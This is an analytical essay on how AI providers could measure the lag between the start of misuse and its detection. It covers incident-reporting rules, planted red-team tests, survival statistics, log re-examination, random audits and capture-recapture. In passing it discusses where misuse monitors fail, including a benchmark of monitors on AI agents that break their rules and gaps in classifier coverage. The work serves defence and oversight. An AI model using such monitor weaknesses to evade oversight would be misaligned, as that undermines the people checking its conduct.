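Mandatory incident reports could help a regulator work out when a provider discovered an incident. If a developer in California reports on time, it discovered the incident at most 15 days before the report arrived. But the developer may have detected the misuse before the incident happened. Suppose a provider bans someone in March for asking about weapons, and the person carries out an attack in September. The provider's report of the attack would suggest that it detected the misuse in September, six months later than it actually did.

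The start of the misuse is harder to determine. The only date either state requires is "the date of the critical safety incident", which for an operation that ran for months could mean the first misuse, the day of the harm or a date in between. The developer must also include a short description, but neither law requires it to say when the misuse began.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out how to do so. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories report the start and end dates of the incident, "or best approximations thereof if the precise dates are unclear". They must also describe the chain of events that led to it, and later analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model.

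The EU's rules also cover more incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists, among the harms that make an incident serious, death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets reporting deadlines for these incidents and for serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days. Several of the hacking operations Anthropic described could plausibly qualify, but most propaganda and small scams probably would not.

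The reported start of a serious incident may still be later than the start of the misuse, because a provider could reasonably date the incident from the break-in rather than from the earlier use of a chatbot to choose targets. The chain of events should reveal the earlier use, but only if the provider still has the logs and looks for it. A separate field for the first known misuse would remove this ambiguity. The European Commission's reporting template, published in November 2025, follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

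The main obstacle for outsiders is that they won't see the reports. California and New York both exempt them from public-records laws, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes California's portal as confidential. Each state will publish only an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the serious-incident part of the EU's Code, reports go to authorities, and no one is required to publish them.

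Confidentiality is reasonable because a detailed report could help attackers or expose victims. A summary could still give the number of incidents in each range of lags, such as under a week or over six months. But if there are only a few incidents a year, even those counts might identify a company.

Even if the regulators published the lags and every developer reported everything the law required, the average lag would not describe typical misuse, because operations that run longer have more time to cause serious harm. If an operation in the worked example needed 60 days to do enough damage to be reportable, the provider would report about 24 of its 760 caught cases a year, with a mean lag of 153 days.

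An analyst could partly correct for this because the rule is known. With constant hazards, quiet operations that reach day 60 last another 100 days on average, as long as a new one would, so subtracting 60 days from their mean lag of 160 gives the true mean of 100. In practice, harm builds up at different rates in different operations, so the correction is less exact, but it would still be easier to justify than one for a company's private decisions about which cases to publish.

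## Measuring lag with planted tests and re-examined logs

Even if regulators published every incident report, investigators would still have to reconstruct the start dates. A provider can get better dates by having authorised testers stage misuse at recorded times. It can also search its old logs with a newer detector, which may find violations that the original monitoring missed.

### How a planted test works

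A small group at the provider, or an outside firm, opens accounts and runs simulated operations against made-up targets. The testers keep a confidential register of the accounts and the time of each one's first rule-breaking request. The provider's reviewers and investigators don't see the register, so they handle these accounts like any others. When they identify an operation as misuse, the testers record the time and step in before anyone reports it to the police.

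The register can also record the times of the first automated signal and the ban. The provider can then see whether most of the delay comes before a classifier flags the account or while the flag waits for a reviewer. Testing the classifier alone would not measure that wait. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, must evaluate monitoring and alerting too. It warns that frequent false alarms can wear reviewers out and hide real incidents. Planted tests add to the reviewers' workload, so too many of them could lengthen the lag.

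A test that the provider never notices stays in the register as a right-censored case. The Kaplan-Meier method therefore works for planted tests, although it fails on a list of caught cases.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator by hand

Suppose a provider plants ten tests on various dates and ends the study on a single day. (These tests are separate from the worked example.) It detects five, after 2, 3, 6, 14 and 28 days. When the study ends, the other five have gone undetected for 10, 20, 40, 60 and 60 days.

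| Lag | Tests undetected and still running just before | Detected | Estimated share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 3 days | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 6 days | 8 | 1 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 14 days | 6 | 1 | 70% × 5/6 = 58% |
| 28 days | 4 | 1 | 58% × 3/4 = 44% |

Each row multiplies the previous share by the fraction of tests that got past that day unnoticed. The number of tests drops from eight to six between day 6 and day 14 because the provider detected one on day 6 and another had run for only 10 days when the study ended. That test counts for the 10 days it ran and then leaves the calculation. In general, if *n*ⱼ tests are undetected and running just before lag *j*, and the provider detects *d*ⱼ of them at that lag, the estimated share still undetected after *t* days is

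S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ), over all lags *j* up to *t*.

The median lag is 28 days, when the share of tests still undetected first falls below half. Counting only the five detected tests would give a median of 6 days, which is too short. Treating the undetected tests as caught on their last day gives 17 days, which is also too short.

The mean time to detection can't be estimated, because an estimated 44% of tests are still undetected at 60 days and nobody knows how much longer they would go unnoticed. The analyst can instead calculate the area under the curve up to day 60, which shows that a test went unnoticed for an average of 33 of its first 60 days. With only ten tests, the 95% confidence interval for the share still undetected after 28 days is wide, from roughly 10% to 78%.

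The method requires that tests stop for reasons unrelated to how close the provider is to detecting them. Ending all tests on the same date satisfies this. If testers instead withdrew whenever they thought a reviewer was getting suspicious, the remaining tests would be the harder ones to detect, and the estimated lag would be too long.

The worked example's average of 109 days to catch operations that never stopped assumes that actors who quit are as easy to catch as those who stay, which can't be tested with real cases. Planted tests meet this assumption by design, because the testers don't quit out of nervousness.

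### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the provider detects all 30 of its planted tests within 60 days. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of detecting all 30 is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* tests with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the provider misses fewer than 1% of such operations takes about 300 tests without a miss. One miss in 30 tests raises the limit from 10% to about 15%.

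The rule assumes the tests are independent. Thirty runs of the same script are closer to one test than to 30, because a classifier that recognises the script once will probably recognise it every time. The result also applies only to the time allowed for detection, so a provider that catches every test within 60 days may still take 59 days each time.

### Why tests may be easier to catch than real misuse

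The main weakness of planted tests is that testers base them on misuse they know about. The provider has usually trained its detectors on the same cases.

In the worked example, the provider detects 99.5% of conspicuous operations within 60 days if they keep running. If all 30 tests were conspicuous, it would have an 87% chance of catching them all. If all 30 were quiet, it would catch only about three. A provider that misses four out of five real quiet operations could therefore truthfully report that it had caught every test. It should publish test results separately for conspicuous and quiet operations, as it should for real cases.

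Tests also get easier to catch each time the provider uses them. Anthropic uses what its investigators find to improve its classifiers. If a provider did the same with planted tests, repeating the tests would measure how well the detectors had learned them. The testers need new scenarios for each round, or the provider has to keep the tests out of its training data.

Outside testers can help because they bring experience from other companies. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that internal teams know the systems well but can have blind spots. However, no tester can simulate misuse that nobody has thought of, so planted tests probably underestimate how long novel operations go undetected.

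Other features of a test can instead lengthen the measured lag. The Forum says that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that estimates of risk err on the side of caution. Testers with more access than ordinary offenders may go unnoticed for longer. Giving them that access is sensible when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but estimating typical lag requires testers who resemble typical offenders.

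### Whether staff awareness distorts the result

Reviewers would probably learn that the provider plants tests, even if they don't know which accounts are tests, and they might look harder as a result. If testing is permanent, they will look harder at real operations too, so the measured lag is still accurate. A two-week exercise that everyone knows about would measure only how reviewers perform during those two weeks.

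The Forum describes exercises in which a red team attacks while a "blue team" defends and monitors. If the blue team knows an attack is coming, it is likely to respond faster than on a normal day.

Reviewers' awareness of the testing causes more trouble if they can tell which accounts are tests. They might rush those cases to improve the score, or set aside a real case they mistake for a test. To check, before anyone opens the register, the provider could ask reviewers to guess whether each confirmed case was a test. If they guess no better than chance, they probably can't tell. The provider could also compare how quickly reviewers handle real alerts before and during the testing.

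### What developers test now

Published guidance focuses on whether safeguards stop misuse and has much less on how quickly the provider notices it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends red-teaming, tests on existing datasets, outside assessment and regular reassessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises testing systems as developers will deploy them and monitoring the safeguards afterwards. For that monitoring, it suggests tracking detection accuracy, trends in attack complexity and how often interventions succeed, but does not include time to detection.

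Current evaluations may leave out more than detection time. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, they focus largely on safeguards in the model itself and omit parts of the wider system, including monitoring after deployment.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a lag. It describes a hypothetical developer whose red team tries to get an AI assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards. The curves measure the effort that misuse takes, which lets the developer estimate how many people that effort would deter.

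In the main evaluation, the developer doesn't ban the testers, because constant bans would interrupt their work. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate evaluation determines how large the penalty should be. Since the developer already knows when each ban would have come, it could calculate the time from onset to ban with little extra work if it also recorded each tester's first violation. But the figure would describe intensive testing by people looking for weaknesses, not an operation mixed in with ordinary traffic.

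*StepShield* (2026) measures the timing of detection separately. It tests monitors on generated records of AI agents that break their rules, and finds that widely used monitors that match text patterns give false confidence. Like the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, it can show how early in a record a monitor raises the alarm, but not how many days a company takes to act on it. No provider appears to have published detection lags from planted tests in its normal traffic.

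### Searching old logs with a newer detector

Providers keep improving their detectors, and they can run each improved version on stored logs. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing signals for attacks in which an AI carries out many steps by itself. Searching old logs for these signals could uncover operations that nobody noticed at the time, and date the earliest match in each.

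Re-examining logs could also improve the dates of known cases. In the made-up operation from the first section, the actual lag is 24 days, but it appears to be 10 if the first automated signal is the earliest known misuse. If a newer classifier identifies a request from 11 days before that signal as part of the same operation, the lag is at least 21 days.

Some detectors are harder to apply to old logs than others. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that detects patterns in a model's internal calculations as it produces an answer. Logs of prompts and responses don't contain those calculations, so the provider would have to run the old conversations through a model again.

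False alarms can also easily make the earliest match misleading. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one innocent request in 10,000, and a customer made 20,000 innocent requests before a thief stole their key. The detector has an 86% chance of flagging at least one of those requests, which would place the start of the misuse too early, perhaps by years. An investigator therefore needs to confirm the earliest match before using its date.

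### Finding old attacks on 11 million computers

Security researchers have used this design on a large scale. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before the flaw is publicly known. Antivirus software had little chance of recognising these attacks when they happened. But the security company Symantec had kept records of about 300 million different program files that people downloaded on 11 million computers, whether or not the files looked suspicious.

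Bilge and Dumitras started from publicly disclosed flaws. For each flaw, they identified the files that Symantec's antivirus software had later linked to attacks exploiting it, then searched the download records for the earliest copy of any of those files. If that copy appeared before the flaw's disclosure, they counted a zero-day attack lasting from that download until the disclosure.

They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a mean of 312 days and a median of 8 months. The individual dates listed in the paper give a mean of 360 days and a median of about 9 months.

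Public records included a date when attack code became available for only four of the flaws, and that date was always within a day of the disclosure. But the download records showed that attackers had already been using those four flaws for 8 to 30 months.

The durations still have errors at both ends. The software's maker may have learned of a flaw before the public did, so the time to discovery could be shorter than the time to disclosure. The download records began only in February 2008, so they can't show whether an attack started earlier. Sorting the attacks by year of disclosure, using the dates in the paper, shows how much this limit affects the durations.

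| Year of disclosure | Flaws | Mean duration | Longest duration the records could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 159 days | About 11 months |
| 2009 | 8 | 227 days | About 23 months |
| 2010 | 6 | 506 days | About 35 months |
| 2011 | 2 | 657 days | About 47 months |

Much of the apparent fourfold increase in attack length over three years could come from the records covering a longer period. Two of the 18 attacks first appear on February 5 and 13, 2008, within days of the start of the data, and may well be older. Bilge and Dumitras advise treating their durations as lower bounds.

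### What a log search misses

A search finds only what the newer detector can recognise. Bilge and Dumitras could look only for attacks already identified by the time of their study. Even among those, they missed 24 of the 31 zero-day flaws that they say Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. (The paper's yearly counts add up to 43, which would make the share missed higher.) Some of the missed attacks came through web pages or documents, which the download records didn't cover. Others had so few targets that they may not have reached any of the 11 million computers.

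Four of the 18 flaws the researchers found had each appeared on only one computer before disclosure. With records from half as many computers, they would probably have missed about two of those four. An AI provider that searched a random tenth of its accounts to save money would miss about nine in ten operations that used only one account.

A search also can't find anything the provider has already deleted. In the worked example, about 55 quiet operations are running at any moment. If the provider keeps 30 days of logs and its new detector recognises every violation, it will find all 55, but only 14 of them began within those 30 days. For the other 41, the provider learns only that the misuse had lasted at least 30 days.

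### Choosing between the two designs

| | Planted tests | Log search |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Exact | Earliest recognisable violation still in the logs |
| Undetected misuse | Stays in the data as right-censored tests | Appears only if the new detector recognises it |
| Main costs | Testers' and reviewers' time over months | Storage, computing and checking of matches |
| Privacy | No customer conversations needed | Automated scanning of many innocent conversations |
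| Question about lag it answers best | Time to catch operations that never stop | Duration of all operations; also improves the lag of caught cases |

A log search can estimate how long all operations last because it includes those that stopped unnoticed. The provider should count only operations that began within the period the logs cover, since long operations are otherwise overrepresented. Operations still active at the end of that period are right-censored, so the Kaplan-Meier method works here too, with the end of the operation as the event instead of detection. But with 30 days of logs, the curve can't extend beyond 30 days.

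The detection lag is less useful for operations that only the search uncovers, because it depends on when the provider decided to search. Running the same search six months later would add six months to every such lag, provided the logs still existed.

The Frontier Model Forum calls stored logs valuable and cost-effective, but says comprehensive logging raises significant privacy concerns. A provider can limit the intrusion by letting people read only the conversations the detector matches and publishing only dates and counts. Customers with zero-retention contracts will mostly be missing from the results. If they differ from other customers, the misuse of their accounts may differ too.

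Planted tests avoid the privacy problem, but many are needed when detection is slow. In the worked example, the provider would take an average of 500 days to catch quiet operations that never stopped, and it detects only 11% of them in the first 60 days. To estimate that average with a standard error of 20%, it would need about 25 detections, which would take about 220 quiet tests lasting up to 60 days each. For conspicuous operations, 25 or 26 tests would be enough.

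## Estimating how much misuse was missed

To estimate how much real misuse it missed in total, a provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on its detectors. Planted tests and log searches can't show that total. Caught cases can't either, because a provider that catches 90% of operations could report the same list of detection lags as one that catches 10%.

### Reviewing accounts at random

In a random audit, people or an AI model review a random sample of accounts, including ones that no classifier has flagged. An account whose owner has evaded every classifier is as likely to be in the sample as any other.

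Reviewers make mistakes, so the share of accounts they flag is not the share involved in misuse. Their sensitivity is the share of misused accounts that they flag, and their specificity is the share of innocent accounts that they leave alone. Medical screening has the same problem, and in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and gave a correction.

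Let π be the true share of misused accounts, *p* the share that reviewers flag, *Se* their sensitivity and *Sp* their specificity. Some flags are correct and others are false alarms, so

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI reviewers:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose reviewers flag 0.2% of accounts. They catch 80% of the accounts misusing the service (sensitivity) and clear 99.9% of innocent ones (specificity). The true share of misusing accounts is then (0.002 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), or about 0.125%. Out of 100,000 accounts, about 125 are misusing the service. The reviewers flag 100 of those and about 100 innocent accounts, so about half of their flags are wrong.

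When misuse is this rare, a tiny change in specificity has a large effect on the estimate.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated share of misused accounts |
|---|---|
| 99.8% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0.125% |
| 99.95% | 0.19% |
| 100% | 0.25% |

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of data. If reviewers wrongly flagged 10 of 10,000 accounts known to be innocent, the 95% confidence interval for their false-alarm rate would run from 0.05% to 0.18%. The true share of misused accounts could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.19%.

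A 2020 study of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara, California, had this problem. Of the 3,330 people tested, 50 were positive. The test had also given 2 false positives among 401 samples known to have no antibodies, a rate of 0.5%. With so few samples, the real rate could have been 1.5%, which would produce about 50 positives even if nobody had been infected. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, reanalysed the data and concluded that they were consistent with 0% to 2% of people having had the virus. In New York State, where infection was far more common than false positives, the range was 13% to 17%.

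Unlike the antibody researchers, an AI provider can investigate each flagged account more closely. If specialists check every flag and remove the false alarms, specificity no longer matters much, and the true share is roughly the confirmed share divided by the sensitivity.

Sensitivity is harder to establish because nobody knows what the reviewers missed. Planting test cases in the sample would give an estimate, but it would be too high if the test cases are easier to recognise than real misuse. The formula also assumes that sensitivity is the same throughout the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes this assumption where it applies the correction to 65,704 pairs drawn from peer reviews.

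No formula can recover the true rate from an audit that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an automated check on the conversations of an AI agent that takes food orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, though human review confirmed 23 defects in them. With no flags, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate.

The AI reviewer behind that check noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. A provider should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole review process, including what happens after a reviewer notices something. Zhang and colleagues also found that the process was worst at catching defects that become visible only when several messages are compared. A careful attacker's misuse may also be visible only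 that way.

### From a share of accounts to a number of days

Suppose the provider in the worked example has 61,600 active accounts and, for simplicity, each operation uses one account. An estimate of 0.125% means about 77 operations are running.

If the number of running operations is steady, it gives their mean duration:

mean duration = operations running / operations starting per day.

With 77 operations running at any time, a year contains about 28,000 days of misuse. Divided among the 1,000 operations that begin each year, that is an average of 28 days each. Dividing the 77 running operations by the 2.74 that begin each day gives the same result. Epidemiologists often use this relationship in reverse. For example, *Type 1 diabetes in 2017* estimates how many people have the disease by multiplying new cases per year by the average number of years patients live with it.

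A provider usually doesn't know how many operations start each day, but it does know how many it detects. In the worked example, it detects 2.08 a day. Dividing the 77 active operations by this rate gives an upper limit of 37 days on the mean duration, because in a steady state at least as many operations must start as the provider detects. The limit is useful because it can be calculated without start dates or an assumption about how many operations end unnoticed.

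Cancer researchers make a similar calculation to estimate how long a tumour is detectable before it causes symptoms. Eight of the studies reviewed in *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening* divided the number of cancers that screening found by the rate at which cancers are normally diagnosed. This method is inaccurate if many of the cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms. Those cancers are like misuse operations that end unnoticed, because both count as running cases but not as detections.

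The upper limit can fall below the true mean when misuse is growing. If the true mean were 28 days and the number of new operations doubled every 90 days, dividing running operations by daily starts would give only 19 days, because many of the running operations would have just begun. Dividing by daily detections, which is supposed to give a figure above the true mean, would give 27 days.

Sampling error also makes the estimated mean duration uncertain. In a random sample of 10,000 accounts, reviewers with 80% sensitivity would find about 10 operations, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean duration would run from 13 to 52 days, even if the provider knew the sensitivity and the number of daily starts exactly.

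A wrong assumption about sensitivity could cause a larger error than a small sample. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of conspicuous operations but only 20% of quiet ones, and the provider assumes 80% for both. The provider would wrongly estimate that 40 operations are running and that they last 15 days on average. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

The provider also has to decide which accounts and periods of activity belong to the same operation. If each quiet operation used five accounts and reviewers treated every account as a separate operation, they would count 297 running operations instead of 77. Dividing 297 by the true number of daily starts would then give 108 days.

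Gaps in activity also make misuse hard to count. *Estimating Morbidity Rates Based on Routine Electronic Health Records in Primary Care* varied how long a patient must go without a visit before the next one counts as a new illness. For colds and similar infections, raising the gap from 4 to 16 weeks cut the rate of new illnesses from 60.6 to 50.3 per 1,000 person-years and raised the rate of existing illness from 54.9 to 61.6. Likewise, a provider that treats a returning scammer's activity as one long operation will record fewer starts and longer durations than one that treats each return as new.

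### Whether Clio could supply the sample

Anthropic already has a tool for studying large random samples of conversations, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and another check removes groups whose descriptions reveal private information. Analysts can browse the results without reading the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

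In its ordinary form, Clio would be a poor way to count misuse because it drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes a privacy attack on Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. An espionage operation running from one account would not appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues themselves say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

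But Anthropic runs Clio differently for safety work. It leaves out the minimum group sizes and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one case, this version of Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. An audit that sampled single conversations would have missed this operation, so audits should sample accounts and let reviewers look for related ones.

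Tamkin and colleagues ran something close to a random audit of Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate a random sample of Claude.ai conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was, then compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The ratings and flags generally agreed, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

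This comparison shows where the classifiers were weak, but not how much misuse they missed. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct. In an audit, people would check some of those ratings to measure the model's sensitivity and specificity. The published results also cover only individual users on free and Pro plans. Safety runs include some API traffic but exclude certain accounts, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements. This limited coverage is a serious gap for measuring cyber misuse, since several attackers in Anthropic's published cases used stolen API keys.

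The newer systems in which business customers hold their own logs could help fill this gap, but only if they also ran a separate, more thorough review on a random sample and sent the provider the counts. If the provider receives a signal only when automated monitoring finds something suspicious, it learns nothing about the activity that the monitoring did not flag. The counts would not need to include any conversation content.

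### Comparing two routes of discovery

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. A provider can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to misuse cases it finds in two independent ways.

Suppose that in one year a provider's classifiers find 60 operations, outside tips reveal 40, and 12 are on both lists. The classifiers found 12 of the 40 tipped operations, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all operations, the total is

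60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The two lists contain 88 different operations, so the provider and its informants missed an estimated 112. Because only 12 operations appear on both lists, the standard error of the total is about 40, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 280.

The calculation requires that finding a case by one route doesn't change the chance of finding it by the other. Providers routinely break this condition by training classifiers on cases found through tips. The next table shows how the estimate changes while the true total stays at 200.

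| Situation | Found by classifiers | Found by tips | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| Tips train the classifiers | 72 | 40 | 24 | 120 |
| Early bans prevent some tips | 60 | 32 | 4 | 480 |

In the middle row, the classifiers learn from the tips and find 12 more of the tipped operations. The provider still knows of the same 88 operations, but the estimated number of missed ones falls from 112 to 32. In the bottom row, the provider bans eight operations before outsiders have a chance to notice them, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

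Even if the two routes share no information, both may find the same easy cases. Suppose 100 operations are careless enough that each route finds half of them, and another 100 are so well hidden that each route finds only 2%. The estimate is then about 108 operations instead of 200, so it leaves out nearly all the well-hidden ones. This is probably the most serious problem for misuse, because a skilled actor will try to avoid both the provider and outside investigators.

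The two routes can also be two reviewers checking the same sample. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 of the food-ordering conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If all the flags were correct, the estimated total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17. The second reviewer apparently found about half of the defective conversations, and a provider could use comparisons like this to roughly estimate its auditors' sensitivity. The estimate would still leave out anything that neither reviewer could recognise.

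Outside investigators have sources that a provider lacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes how the company Gambit Security reached an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and project files for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Check Point Research, another security group, monitored the infrastructure behind malware called VoidLink and reconstructed how and when its developer had used AI. Such evidence could establish start dates and add cases to the outside list. But most attacks never become public, and many investigations don't go deep enough to show whether the attacker used AI.

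The provider also has to recognise when both lists contain the same operation. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later linked the method to GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group it had caught using Claude. This could count as an overlap only if neither company's discovery depended on the other's. The Central African propaganda operation, which was exposed by a tip, belongs on the outside list alone unless Anthropic's own systems had also flagged the account. Providers could make the method usable by recording how they found each case and whether another route would have found it.

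### Cartel members caught more than once

*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2014) uses capture-recapture to estimate how often the European Commission catches cartels. It compares the years in which the Commission caught the same firm, rather than two routes of discovery. The working-paper version (Ormosi, 2011) covers 492 firms caught by 2005, 94 of them repeat offenders. The data Ormosi released for the 2014 version extend to 2009 and include 588 firms.

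Suppose the Commission catches a firm in year 1 and again in year 3. The firm must have remained catchable in year 2, so the Commission had a chance to catch it that year and didn't. If *s* is the chance of remaining catchable from one year to the next and *p* is the yearly chance of being caught, this sequence has the probability

s × (1 − p) × s × p.

The method finds the values of *s* and *p* that make all the firms' records most probable. In the working paper, *p* varies from year to year and was below 20% in all but three years. Only 29% of firms remained catchable in the year after they were caught, compared with 88% a year after that. The others may have gone out of business, stopped colluding or learned to avoid detection.

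According to the 2011 abstract, less than a fifth of all cartels are discovered, but the estimate is a yearly rate. A firm with a 15% chance of being caught each year would have a 56% chance of being caught at least once in five years.

Ormosi considers the rate an upper limit for all cartels, because firms that the Commission never catches are probably harder to catch than those in the data. But the method also counts a firm that didn't collude in year 2 as one that escaped detection that year, which makes the estimated rate too low. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

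A provider could try the same analysis on actors who come back after a ban, such as the operator of the covert platform for life scientists, but it would have to recognise them. Someone who returns under a new identity and isn't caught again looks the same in the data as someone who has quit.

### What surfaced after Arthur Andersen collapsed

Corporate fraud offers a different kind of evidence. In 2001, Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. That year, an accounting scandal at one of its clients, Enron, destroyed Andersen's reputation. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists also looked for similar frauds, as did investors who profit from falling share prices.

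Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, then

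share normally caught = rate of fraud revealed at other companies / rate revealed at former Andersen clients.

For frauds exposed by auditors, the published figures imply 7 cases among the former Andersen clients and 14 among the others. The rates are 1.98% and 0.58%, so the share normally caught is 0.58/1.98, or 29%. Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation with three other measures.

| Measure | Cases in both groups | Estimated share normally caught |
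|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate of the share of fraud that normally comes to light is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines the top two measures, because new auditors are most likely to uncover accounting problems. They divide the rate of fraud that normally comes to light by this share and estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

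Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with, which could have been another explanation for the difference in exposed fraud. They compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000, using frauds that later came to light and statistical scores that predict accounting manipulation. From 2004 to 2006, after the intense scrutiny had passed, fraud again came to light at similar rates in both groups. This also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

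The scrutiny probably didn't find everything. About a quarter of the clients kept their audit partner, who moved with them to a new firm. Enron also made auditors and regulators more alert at other companies. Both facts would make the estimated share too high, so Dyck and colleagues call it an upper limit.

That conclusion is less certain if new auditors were stricter. An auditor afraid of becoming the next Andersen might demand corrections to accounts that another competent auditor would have accepted. Some of the extra cases would then not be hidden fraud, and the true share caught would be higher than the estimate. The lawsuits don't resolve this, because they were settled without a court deciding whether anyone had intended to deceive.

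The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud also depends on very few cases. When Dyck and colleagues excluded communications and transport companies, the estimate rose from 29% to 59% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from 100%. The estimate based on corrected accounts rose only from 34% to 36%. The evidence that much misreporting goes unnoticed is therefore stronger than the evidence that two thirds of serious fraud goes unnoticed.

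### What could force similar scrutiny of AI users

A comparable event for AI services would have to expose some customers to much closer scrutiny than others, for reasons unrelated to how likely they were to be misusing the service. It would also have to be unexpected, so that offenders had no time to leave or delete their conversations.

The closest parallel would be the sudden failure of a company that resells access to AI models. If its customers had to move to the provider and go through new checks, the provider could review their past activity and compare the results with those for its existing customers. This would work only if the reseller had kept logs and its customers were no more likely to misuse AI than the provider's existing ones. A reseller with lax rules might well have attracted people who wanted to avoid the provider's checks.

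Police could also seize a criminal marketplace that sold stolen AI keys. If its records listed 300 keys and the provider had already disabled 90 of them for misuse, the provider had caught 30% of that group. This figure would not apply to people who misuse accounts they opened themselves. The sale dates could also show roughly when the misuse of each key began.

Some customers are temporarily exempt from Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, so Anthropic could also check whether it finds more misuse among customers who lost zero data retention than among those who kept it. But Anthropic announced the rule, so offenders could have moved to another model, and the exempt customers may differ from the rest.

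A provider could set up a comparison deliberately by choosing accounts at random for intensive review and leaving the others under ordinary monitoring, without telling account holders which group they were in. If ordinary monitoring found misuse on 4 in 10,000 accounts and intensive review found it on 12 in 10,000 over the same period, ordinary monitoring would catch at most about a third of the accounts with misuse, provided the reviewers confirmed every case by the same standard. Random selection would remove the main doubt about the Andersen study, because the two groups would differ only by chance.
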